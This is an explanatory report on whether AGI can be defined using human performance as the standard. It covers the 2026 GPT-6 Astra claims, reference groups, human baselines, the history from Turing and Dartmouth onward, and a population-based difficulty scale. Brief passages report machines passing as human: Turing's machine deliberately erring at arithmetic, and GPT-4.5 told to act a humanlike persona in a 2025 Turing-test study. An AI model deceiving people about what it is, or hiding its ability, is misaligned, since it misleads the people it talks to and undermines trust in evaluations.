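# Whether artificial general intelligence can be defined when humans are the standard

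## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for an AI system that is both capable and broad, usually by comparison with people. It is usually contrasted with a program that does one job, such as playing chess. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gives a common definition, which is a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The comparison with people dates back to the first use of the term, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) attributes to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Several companies now say they intend to build AGI, but they disagree on what it is.

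That disagreement became hard to ignore in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) also quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Within days Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

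Others saw the same results and did not conclude that Astra was AGI. One of its most striking scores came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called the model meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the score was impressive but not proof of AGI, and he expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

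None of these people disputed the scores. A similar argument followed in 2023 when researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in the model GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed on what the model did and disagreed on whether that counted as AGI. More results of the same kind would probably not have settled either argument, because the two sides had no shared rule for deciding which scores would qualify a model as AGI. More such results have since appeared, and by November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 as well.

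### The definitions to compare

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grades systems on five levels of performance, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person), and considers breadth separately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI", and the Chinese technology commentator 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, links the company's use of that term to risk. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It measures systems against that standard with tests from ten areas of human mental ability and gives the result as a percentage, the AGI score. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill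 a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

A system could have one of these properties without another. Suppose a model does most paid jobs better than people because its makers trained it extensively on each one, but it needs ten thousand rounds to learn a new card game. It meets OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's. The reverse is true of a model that learns anything as quickly as a person does but hasn't yet learned a trade. The question of whether "AGI" has arrived can't be answered until the person asking says which of these properties they mean.

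### Terms for judging a definition

An operational definition tells the reader what to observe or measure to decide whether a term applies. For example, defining fever as "the body's response to an infection" is informative but doesn't tell a parent how to check for it, while "a reading of 38°C or more on a thermometer under the tongue" is operational. Most definitions of AGI lie somewhere between the two. OpenAI's charter gives a comparison (outperforming humans) and a domain (economically valuable work), but no list of jobs and no procedure for the comparison. DeepMind's levels are closer to operational, and their lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, calls the scheme "very practical". But Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the original paper left open which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from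 a general one, and how to establish the human skill levels.

A test needs a written procedure, but the procedure may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality that its makers want to measure. If a swimming school graded children with a written quiz about strokes, the marks would be consistent, but some of the top scorers would be unable to swim.

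An exam that is valid for people can be much less valid for a machine. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam does not test, such as working out what a client wants from an angry letter, and employers rely on that. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with the same score may not have those other abilities, and that such exams do not distinguish flexible learning from repeating training data.

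Tests written for machines raise a similar difficulty. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, José Hernández-Orallo suggests that the first ARC-AGI test, a set of coloured-grid puzzles from 2019, may only have measured how well a model recognises images. The AI researcher Toby Walsh accepts that the 2026 version does measure fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, but he objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that this is only one part of AGI, and he doubts that there will ever be a single test for all of it. ARC Prize more or less agrees, describing the test as tightly bounded in scope and format in its own account of the Astra result. The scores still have value, but these problems limit what anyone can infer from them.

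A comparison with humans also needs a reference group, the set of people with whom a system is compared. The choice of group can reverse the verdict. A girl who runs 100 metres in 14 seconds is fast for her school year but would come last in an Olympic final. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation, raised this problem with another of OpenAI's phrases, "generally smarter than humans". "Which humans? Smarter at what?" she asked Information Age. Existing definitions use different reference groups. DeepMind's lowest level refers to unskilled people and its highest to all skilled people. The AGI score refers to a well-educated adult. A definition common in expert surveys, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes, refers to how well "a typical human" would carry out most professions. METR applies an expert standard when it uses the term itself.

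The human baseline is the chosen group's performance on the same test that the AI system takes, and it depends on small decisions about how to measure that performance. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level of each game, the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. Because this median excludes people who gave up, a model that beats the baseline has beaten the typical successful player, which is a somewhat higher standard than the typical person.

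The last two terms, performance and generality, explain much of the disagreement. Performance is how well a system does a given task, and generality is the breadth of tasks or situations in which it does well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls them depth and breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it does arithmetic faster than any person and can do nothing else. By contrast, the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, would attempt a wide range of tasks, such as writing a poem or a recipe or answering a legal question, but did most of them badly.

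An average score doesn't show whether a system does one task well or many tasks poorly. On ten tasks marked out of 100, a system that gets 100 on one task and 0 on the rest has the same average, 10, as a system that gets 10 on every task. The first resembles a calculator and the second an early chatbot. Real systems have a jagged profile, meaning they are far better than people in some areas and far worse in others, so anyone who publishes one number for general intelligence has to decide how much a strength in one area may make up for a weakness in another.

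It also matters whether a speaker has generality or high performance in mind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, emphasizes generality and so thinks AGI arrived with the early language models. He complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people who now use the word mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Someone who requires high performance on every kind of task will find his date absurdly early, though the two may agree about what any given model can do.

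### Three uses of the human comparison

"The human standard" has at least three separate uses, though critics often attack it as if it had only one. An older comparison, between horses and engines, helps to keep them apart. A horse pulling a plough was proof that something could pull a plough. The horse was also a unit, since engineers rated steam engines in horsepower. Somebody might even have made matching a horse the goal, and declared the engine complete once it did. Nobody had to accept all three uses, and an engineer could rate a locomotive at a thousand horsepower without thinking that its purpose was to match a horse.

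Some people argue that general intelligence is possible because humans have it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects this premise. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. Her reason is that different problems need different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion formally, arguing that human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of tasks and satisfies no formal notion of generality. A defender can reply that generality need not be perfect. One person can learn to drive, cook and keep accounts, and a machine with that much breadth would be remarkable even if it met no formal definition of generality. This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the idea that "general" means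 able to do anything.

As a unit of measurement, humans supply the scale on which testers report results. ARC Prize, for example, compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by the median successful player. Astra used fewer actions than that player on 96% of levels. Gopnik's objection does not affect this figure, which means the same thing whether or not any human is generally intelligent. Variation among humans is a problem, however. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that "human" is an ill-defined comparator because people differ in development, education, culture and access to tools. Testers can partly fix this by naming the group, measuring it and publishing the conditions, but the result then concerns that group, and a headline about "humans" overstates it.

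Using the human level as a finishing line gives the word AGI its drama, because it makes that level the point at which the goal is reached. Ben Goertzel, one of the people who popularised the term, has never thought much of this use. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he says in Musser's article, because there is no reason to expect that humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. His objection leaves open whether machines can reach that level, and he could still use human baselines without contradiction. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that the human level is not a single threshold. The best answer to Goertzel is that an arbitrary point on a scale of intelligence may still matter a great deal in practice. Wages, professional licences and much of the law assume that certain work needs a person, and machines that could do that work would make the assumption false.

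The three uses are partly connected. Most definitions set their finishing line in human units, so a vague unit makes the line vague. A flawed finishing line does not undermine the unit, because someone can abandon the line and keep the unit, much as engineers kept horsepower.

### When a definition is measurable, and when it is meaningful

In this report, a definition is measurable if two independent testers who apply it to the same system reach the same verdict. Two nurses with two thermometers will nearly always agree on whether a child has a fever. They may disagree at 37.9°C, but a few borderline cases do not make a definition unmeasurable. For testers to agree this reliably about AGI, its definition must specify the tasks, the reference group, the pass mark and the test conditions.

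Test conditions are easy to overlook. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. If a definition set the pass mark at 80% but didn't specify the harness, two careful testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

A definition is meaningful if applying it gives us information we wanted. An employer may want to know whether a system can run a project for three months without supervision, and a psychologist may want to know whether it learns the way people do. Construct validity is necessary but not sufficient, because a test can measure exactly what its makers intended without measuring anything people wanted to know. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, told Science News, "The problem is that we don't know what we want." In the same article, the computer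 scientist Ben Recht doubts that it matters whether a system is generally intelligent, since its usefulness depends on what it does and what it costs.

Anyone bound by a contract or policy that refers to AGI has good reason to care what the word means, even though Recht may be right about usefulness. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained a trigger tied to AGI, which Brockman said no longer applied, as Siegler records. Some official strategies and policies also refer to AGI, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all of its definitions.

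Either criterion is easy to satisfy alone. METR mentions a definition of AGI as a system that generates $100 billion in profits. Two accountants could agree on whether a system had done so, but one very popular narrow product might pass, so passing would be little evidence of breadth. If AGI is instead defined as "generally smarter than humans", almost everyone would want to know whether a machine qualified, but two testers would probably choose different humans to compare it with.

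## How human thinking became the goal of AI research

### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known early comparison between machines and people, five years before AI had a name. Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but quickly replaced it with a game. To answer the original question, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd.

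A man, a woman and an interrogator play Turing's imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with the other two, and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The man's success rate is therefore the human baseline. Suppose he fools interrogators in 30 games out of 100. A machine that also fools them in 30 has done as well as he did. Later in the paper, Turing had the machine compete against a man instead of a woman, which is closer to what people now call the Turing test.

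The typed messages kept looks and voices out of the contest, and the questions could cover almost any subject. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The interrogator could also ask follow-up questions. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that an examiner could question the machine about its sonnet, such as by asking why it had written "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". Teachers do the same to find out whether a student has understood something or learnt it "parrot fashion". This is a good reply to the worry about parroting, but it doesn't establish that the machine feels anything. Turing pointed out that we can't establish that about other people either.

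Turing was less comfortable with the objection that the imitation game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine might likewise fail to pass as a man, even if it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it wouldn't matter if a machine could be built that played the game well anyway. He therefore treated success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

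The game may even penalise ability. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in his sample dialogue the answer to 34957 plus 70764 comes after 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. The game is therefore a poor measure of machines, but it works better as an argument that machines could think at all. Turing seems to have meant to persuade, since his friend Robin Gandy said that Turing intended the paper more as propaganda than as philosophy.

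### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund a two-month study at Dartmouth College the following summer. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), contains the first recorded use of "artificial intelligence", according to the Oxford English Dictionary entry cited in Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. The proposal started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every aspect of learning, "or any other feature of intelligence", so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

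The Dartmouth proposal conjectures that the features of intelligence can be described exactly, and that an exact description is enough to build a machine from. Neither part of the conjecture mentions humans, but the proposal's next sentence does. It lists the goals for machines, which are to use language, think abstractly, improve themselves, and solve the "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

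Seven research topics follow: automatic computers, language, neuron nets, the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstractions, and randomness and creativity. Several of these are things people do, and neuron nets imitate the brain. Only the topic on the size of a calculation requires a measure, which is of how efficiently a machine calculates, without reference to people.

The best-known definition associated with the proposal describes the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". It comes from a mailing list attached to circulating copies of the proposal. The definition is probably a little later than the proposal itself, because the list includes people who had taken part in the workshop and so was apparently compiled afterward.

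The Dartmouth group used the human comparison in two of the three ways. They took people as proof that machine intelligence is possible. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, for instance, wanted a machine that showed originality, and one of his two plans was to find out how the brain produces it and copy that. The mailing list also set human behaviour as the goal. But the group didn't use humans as a unit of measurement, because they didn't say which tasks counted, which people to compare a machine with, or how well it had to do. They promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems.

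The mailing list also brought back the difficulty that Turing had tried to avoid, because what "would be called intelligent" depends on who is judging. Most people would call a person intelligent for multiplying ten-digit numbers in their head, and by that rule a desk calculator was already intelligent. Marvin Minsky, one of the four, later defined AI as making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by people". Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object that this leaves intelligence undefined.

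### From copying thought to solving single problems

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who both attended the Dartmouth workshop, found a way to measure how closely a program's reasoning steps resembled a person's. Their General Problem Solver, from the late 1950s, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules could handle each one. Newell and Simon asked a student to think aloud while solving a logic problem, then compared the transcript with the program's record of its own steps. They wanted the program to match the student's steps as well as his answer. This test is stricter than the imitation game, because a program that finds a correct proof using steps no person would take fails as a model of human thought.

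But the method only worked for small, well-defined puzzles. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) note that the program could solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but didn't learn. Despite the program's name, they don't regard the problems it solved as general.

The field's leaders expected machines with general intelligence soon. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

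All three predictions failed, but some were easier to check than others. Anyone could see in 1968 that no computer was beating the best chess players. Simon's 1965 prediction at least referred to something observable, the jobs people do. But nobody had a test for the general intelligence of an average human being, so if a laboratory had announced a machine with that intelligence in 1978, critics could have disputed the claim indefinitely. The human standard also changed with each prediction, from the world chess champion to workers in every job to the average person.

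According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, most researchers turned to specialised systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because general intelligence had proved so difficult. A typical example was MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections and could do nothing else. Many researchers assumed that such programs could eventually be combined into a general system. Goertzel and Pennachin doubt this, arguing that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it into a complete mind. Minsky had come to a similar view by 2000, when he complained in an interview that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

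### Defining intelligence as rational action

Other researchers had never wanted AI to imitate people. Their alternative became standard through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which defines AI as the study of agents that act rationally. For each action, a rational agent multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds these up, then takes the action with the highest total. For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between a road that gets it there on time nine days in ten and another that does so six days in ten. If nothing else differs, it should take the first road, even if every human driver takes the second. Russell and Norvig compared their approach to aeronautics, where engineers made progress once they stopped trying to imitate birds.

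This definition avoids the odd requirement that a machine fake mistakes in arithmetic, but it doesn't require breadth. A chess program that always picks the move most likely to win is a rational agent, even though it can only play chess. Someone who wants a *general* system still has to say what range of situations it must handle, and the obvious answer is the range that people handle.

John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop, ended up in roughly this position. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers he last revised in 2007, he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He added that AI need not copy human methods and usually doesn't. But he answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that didn't relate it to human intelligence. He still considered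 human-level AI the field's long-term goal. In 2005 his Stanford colleague Nils Nilsson suggested testing for it by the paid jobs a machine could do.

### How "AGI" got its name

The term AGI was coined twice, independently, and the first use had little to do with AI research. Gubrud (1997) used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* for machines able to replace people throughout industry and the armed forces. He was worried about arms races, and feared that such machines would let a country build up and use weapons without delay or human resistance.

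The second coinage came when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel feared that this title would annoy everyone who worked on narrow systems, so he asked his friends for alternatives. His former employee Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* dates this to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so". The name was in use by August 2002, when Voss (2002) used it in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter written for the collection.

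Goertzel thought the term "AGI" lacked pizazz, as he says in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), and he doubted that any real intelligence could be fully general. But he preferred it to "strong AI", which already had another meaning in philosophy and implied that everyone else's systems were weak. "AGI" also recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

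The book came out in 2007, and a small research community formed around the name, with a workshop in 2006 and regular conferences from 2008. Its members shared a goal but favored different approaches, including logic, neural networks, simulated evolution and mathematical theories of prediction. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that the subject had "a bit of a bad reputation", as if its researchers were trying to build a perpetual motion machine. The most optimistic serious estimates they had heard put AGI five to ten years away, and the most pessimistic centuries away.

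### The two early definitions compared

The definitions of 1997 and 2007 are short enough to compare phrase by phrase.

| What the definition covers | Gubrud, 1997 | Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" | Nothing |
| Knowledge and learning | "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" | "learn to solve new problems" that the system did not know about when its makers created it |
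| Breadth | "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence | "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" |
| Self-direction | Nothing | "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" |

Gubrud's definition mentions humans twice, as a brain and as a worker. The brain is the less useful standard, because nobody knew how much capacity a machine would need to rival it. Turing had reported estimates of the brain's storage that differed by a factor of 100,000, from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. A machine with enough capacity might also be unable to do anything useful. The worker is an easier standard to check, because an observer can see whether a machine does a job without a person. Gubrud's examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He didn't require consciousness,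 or any ability that a job doesn't need. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* omits the words "industrial or military" when it quotes his definition, which makes his standard look broader than it was.

Goertzel and Pennachin deliberately left humans out of their definition. They rejected the name "Human-Level Intelligence" because people are good at some tasks and bad at others, which makes a single human level very hard to define, especially for a machine that doesn't resemble a person. But their own definition isn't measurable. It doesn't specify how many problems make "a variety" or how much self-control is "reasonable", and they offered it only "loosely speaking". For precision, they referred readers to the mathematical work of Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Legg and Hutter published a formula for intelligence in the same year.

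Each definition of AGI includes machines that the other excludes. Suppose a machine could take over any job in a factory or an army and learn whatever facts the job required, but only followed orders and had no understanding of itself. If it matched the brain in complexity and speed, it would be AGI under Gubrud's definition but not under Goertzel and Pennachin's. A machine that directed itself and learned to solve unfamiliar problems in many settings would meet Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, but it would fail Gubrud's if it thought too slowly for any factory or army to use.

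The human standard remained part of the community's ambitions. Goertzel and Wang (2007), in *Advances in artificial general intelligence*, described the aim as "human-style general intelligence", and OpenAI founders Brockman and Sutskever later put people back into the definition itself. *The OpenAI Mission* quotes the Dartmouth conjecture as the founding vision of AI, describes its ultimate aim as "an AGI", and defines AGI, as the company's charter does, by whether it outperforms humans at valuable work. Outperforming humans is a large addition to the conjecture, which is only about describing and simulating intelligence.

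### Whether the field has always moved the goalposts

People who work on AI often complain that critics move the goalposts. A critic says that some ability requires intelligence, then denies it once a machine has that ability. Turing made a similar complaint in 1950. He listed things that people said a machine would never do, such as learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. He found that explaining how a machine might do one of them made little impression, because people thought any mechanical method was "really rather base".

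The charge that people change the standard once a machine meets it requires evidence that the same person accepted the standard beforehand and dropped it only because a machine had met it. Chess is the usual example. In the Dartmouth proposal, Claude Shannon listed it with proving theorems and writing music among "the most advanced human thought activities". Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw went further in 1958, writing that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Ten years later, Goertzel and Pennachin used chess as an example of narrow AI.

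But others had never treated chess as the final goal. Turing suggested it as one possible starting point, and teaching a machine English as another. In 1955 McCarthy hoped for a machine that could "learn to play games well and do other tasks". Deep Blue fell short of that hope. It examined about 200 million positions a second and relied on chess knowledge supplied by its makers, but it did no other tasks. In 1997 McCarthy complained that work on computer chess had become a sport, as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. Those who had expected more from chess had good reason to change their minds, because Deep Blue showed that skill at chess, like passing the bar exam, is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person.

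The Turing test is a harder case for the critics. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A Medley of Potpourri's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which interrogators talked to a person and a machine for five minutes and had to decide which was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time and the machine easily passed by Turing's figure. Anyone who used to regard such a result as sufficient for thinking, and now doesn't, should explain why.

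Some critics rejected the Turing test long before a machine could pass it. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could give all the right answers without understanding any of them, and in 1995 the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford called the test harmful to their field. One of the old objections also applies to the 2025 result. Jones and Bergen had instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, so its score partly reflects how well it acted a role. Neither of the early definitions of AGI includes a conversation test, so GPT-4.5 could pass Turing's test without meeting either definition.

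The charge that people always move the goalposts for AI is fair against some individuals but wrong as a generalization. For much of its history, the field had no agreed standard for success. The Dartmouth group didn't set one, and nobody specified a test for whether a machine had matched Minsky's "average human being". Simon and Newell did name a definite achievement when they predicted that a computer would become chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the score was clear, and people argued about how much the win revealed about intelligence.

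## What "human level" refers to

To check a claim that a system has reached "human level", a reader needs to know which people the testers chose, which tasks they set, and under what conditions the people and the system attempted them. Such claims often leave all of this out. Deep Blue's win, by contrast, was easy to describe because everyone knew the opponent, the game and the rules.

Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions on a tax law test. Crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, average 40 on the same test, and tax accountants average 80. A tester who recruits 50 of each gets a human average of 60 and can report that the model is at human level. Another tester, who recruits 90 crowd workers and 10 accountants, gets an average of 44 and can report that the model is well above human level. Both reports are accurate, although perhaps nobody in either sample got the average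 score.

The choice of tasks is just as open. Microsoft's description of AGI, which *Pathways to AGI* quotes, requires AI to match people "at all tasks", while Google's requires only "most cognitive tasks". A model that matched people at everything except planning a long project could meet Google's definition but not Microsoft's. "Most" has no fixed meaning until someone divides human activity into tasks and counts them. Translating between any two of 50 languages could count as one task, or as 2,450 if each direction between each pair is counted separately.

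Conditions include how much time people have, which tools they can use, what they earn for trying hard and how much they have practised. If the accountants could consult the tax code, they might average 95, and the model would be much further behind without having changed.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much conditions matter when people and models answer questions about pictures. The study took 960 questions from ten existing tests and reduced each to two possible answers, so that guessing would score 50%. Different people saw each question under four sets of conditions.

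| Time to look at the picture | When people read the question | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | Only after the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after the picture | 68.7% |
| As long as they wanted | Only after the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as they wanted | Before and after the picture | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen of them beat the people who had only glimpsed the picture, but only six beat the people who had read the question first and then looked for as long as they wanted. The seven that beat only the first group could be above or below human level, depending on the conditions under which people saw the picture, which few test makers report.

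Kang and colleagues recommend the last set of conditions as the standard because it is closest to how testers treat models. They don't regard scores under those conditions as the best people can do. One of the ten tests, V\*, has questions about small details in large pictures. Its makers published a human score of 99%, but people in the new study scored only 61% under the most favourable conditions. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been too small to make out on a screen without zooming in.

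### Five possible reference groups

Companies rarely say which humans they mean when they define AGI. *Pathways to AGI* points out that their definitions could refer to the best person at each task, a randomly selected person, an average, several people or all of humanity. The choice affects what can be concluded when a system matches the standard.

| Reference group | What a match would show | What it would leave open |
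|---|---|---|
| Median adult | The system can do what most people do without special training | Whether it can do any skilled job |
| Educated adult | It has the knowledge and skills that a good general education provides | Whether it can practise a profession |
| Specialist in each field | It can do skilled tasks in any field to a professional standard | Whether it can do original work at the top of a field |
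| Best human in each field | It equals the leading person in every field | Whether it can do what takes thousands of people |
| Humanity working together | It can do whatever people can achieve collectively | Very little about ability, though cost and safety would still matter |

The median adult is a lower standard than it sounds. Most adults can't read an X-ray or draft a contract in Hungarian, so a system that also can't do these things matches the median adult at both. This standard is informative only for tasks that most people can do, such as following a recipe or explaining a route to a stranger.

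The result also depends on whether testers take the median separately for each task or compare the system with individual people across all tasks. If a village has a baker, a nurse and a mechanic who each score 90 at their own trade and 20 at the other two, the median score at every trade is 20. A machine that scores 30 at all three beats the median at each trade. But each villager's average is about 43, compared with the machine's 30, and the machine is far worse at each trade than the person who practises it.

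A machine that scored 90 at all three trades would match a specialist in each, which no villager comes close to doing. Outside the village, too, no one has ever been a competent surgeon, patent lawyer, structural engineer and translator of Japanese poetry, so a machine that was competent at all four would have a breadth no person has had. "Human level" is therefore a misleading name for this standard, but the standard is still the most useful one for employers, who hire a specialist for each job and don't need one person to do them all.

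Humanity working together is the hardest group to use as a standard, because it can't take a test collectively. A tester could only check whether a system can repeat something that people achieved together, such as designing and building an airliner. The tester would also have to decide whether to compare humanity with one copy of the system or a million copies working together.

### How testers measure people

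Testers often measure their chosen group badly. A 2025 position paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues, *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency*, examined how AI researchers measure human performance. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite it for several widespread faults: small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

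Small samples mislead most when reports omit the uncertainty in their averages. Suppose the true human average on a test is 70% and individual scores typically differ from it by 15 points. The average of ten randomly chosen people will be wrong by five points or more about three times in ten. A model that scores 68% could appear to beat people because the testers happened to recruit a weak group, and readers who saw only the two averages could not tell.

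Kang and colleagues found similar gaps when they checked 101 papers that introduced tests about pictures. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people had taken the test. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. They stress that the original studies may have been careful. But readers can't tell, and nobody can repeat a study under unrecorded conditions.

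Better reporting would partly solve this problem by making each comparison easier to check. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and which resources they could use. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. But if a model scores higher than students on one test and lower than nurses on another, even perfect reports on both tests would not put the results on a common scale.

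### A scale based on the world population

Romero and colleagues try to build such a scale by using the world's whole population as the reference group for every test. They start with test questions that already have published human success rates.

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, an international school survey | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 in mathematics, reading and science |
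| TIMSS, another school survey | Pupils aged about 9 to 14 | 300 in mathematics and science |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Mainly volunteers online, many of them students in the United States | 25 on number and letter series and verbal reasoning |
| UK Biobank, a health study | British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 on verbal and numerical reasoning |
| ReliabilityBench, a test for language models | 189 residents of the United States and Britain | 401, from simple arithmetic to advanced science |

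A language model rates how much each question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. It follows written rules from an earlier project, ADeLe, and the ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. A question about a long railway timetable might require a lot of attention but hardly any knowledge of science.

Language models then estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. In one PISA question, pupils had to use a formula to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The prompt contains the question, this success rate, a description of the pupils and an instruction to estimate what percentage of all living people would succeed under similar exam conditions. The estimate should account for differences in age, education and health, and for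 how much people forget after leaving school.

The estimated share, p, determines the question's difficulty, L:

L = −log_B(p)

The base, B, sets how much harder each level is than the one below. With B = 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten can solve it, level 2 if one in a hundred can, and level 3 if one in a thousand can. If a language model estimated that 10% of the world could work out the walking speed, that question would be at level 1. When Romero and colleagues compare these levels with the ADeLe ratings, they add half a level to every question, which leaves the distances between questions unchanged.

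A question that only one of the roughly eight billion people alive could solve would be at level 9.9. If nobody can solve a question, p is zero and the formula gives no finite level. This matters for claims about superintelligence, because a scale based on human success rates can show that a system outperforms nearly everyone, but not how far it exceeds the most capable person.

Romero and colleagues also found that B = 10 doesn't suit every ability. They estimated the base at about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention and 32 for volume (how long a competent person needs for the task). An increase of three levels therefore reduces the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 130 for knowledge but 4,900 for attention. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. A model at level 3 in both knowledge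 and attention would look balanced on the original scales, but it would be much more exceptional in attention.

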